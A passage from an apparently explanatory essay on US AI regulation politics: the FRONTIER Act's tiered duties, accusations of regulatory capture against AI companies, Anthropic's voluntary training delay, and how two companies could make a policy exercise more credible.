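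How much this matters depends on whom the rules cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's duties depend on what its system can do, and companies that only use other companies' AI tools have the lightest duties. Such a law would spare most of the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect. It would put a heavier burden on start-ups that are close to the frontier or that release their models for anyone to download. Exempting those start-ups would also be risky, because criminals can choose the least guarded model that is good enough. The Axios article notes that safety advocates have long warned about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter to remove most safeguards.

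Other critics share Sacks's suspicion. Vice-President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening lawmakers into restricting open models, after a senator expressed alarm at the company's report of a cyberattack carried out largely with AI, according to tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*. Since LeCun treated a report of real misuse as lobbying, an exercise based on an invented attack would probably meet more suspicion.

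The proposals don't all favour the companies making them. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, though no law required it, and that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that has already slowed down gains if a law makes its rivals slow down too. Wanting a law for that reason is selfish, but the public would still benefit if the safeguards were worth the delay. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Musk wants developers to let competitors review their models before release. This is easier to object to, because a law requiring it would make a newcomer show its unreleased model to the largest companies in the market.

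So far, the influence that critics fear has produced little law. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed none of the rules he wanted. The new majorities in Congress or a disaster may change that.

A and B could make their exercise less open to the charge by inviting people who would lose from the rules the two companies favour, such as a start-up that publishes open-weight models. They could also write down their policy positions before the exercise and publish them with the scenario and a list of who funded it. If both companies recommended afterwards exactly what they had recommended before, lawmakers would have good reason to think the companies had learned nothing about policy from the exercise. A recommendation that goes against A's or B's interests, and that neither had made before, would deserve more attention.
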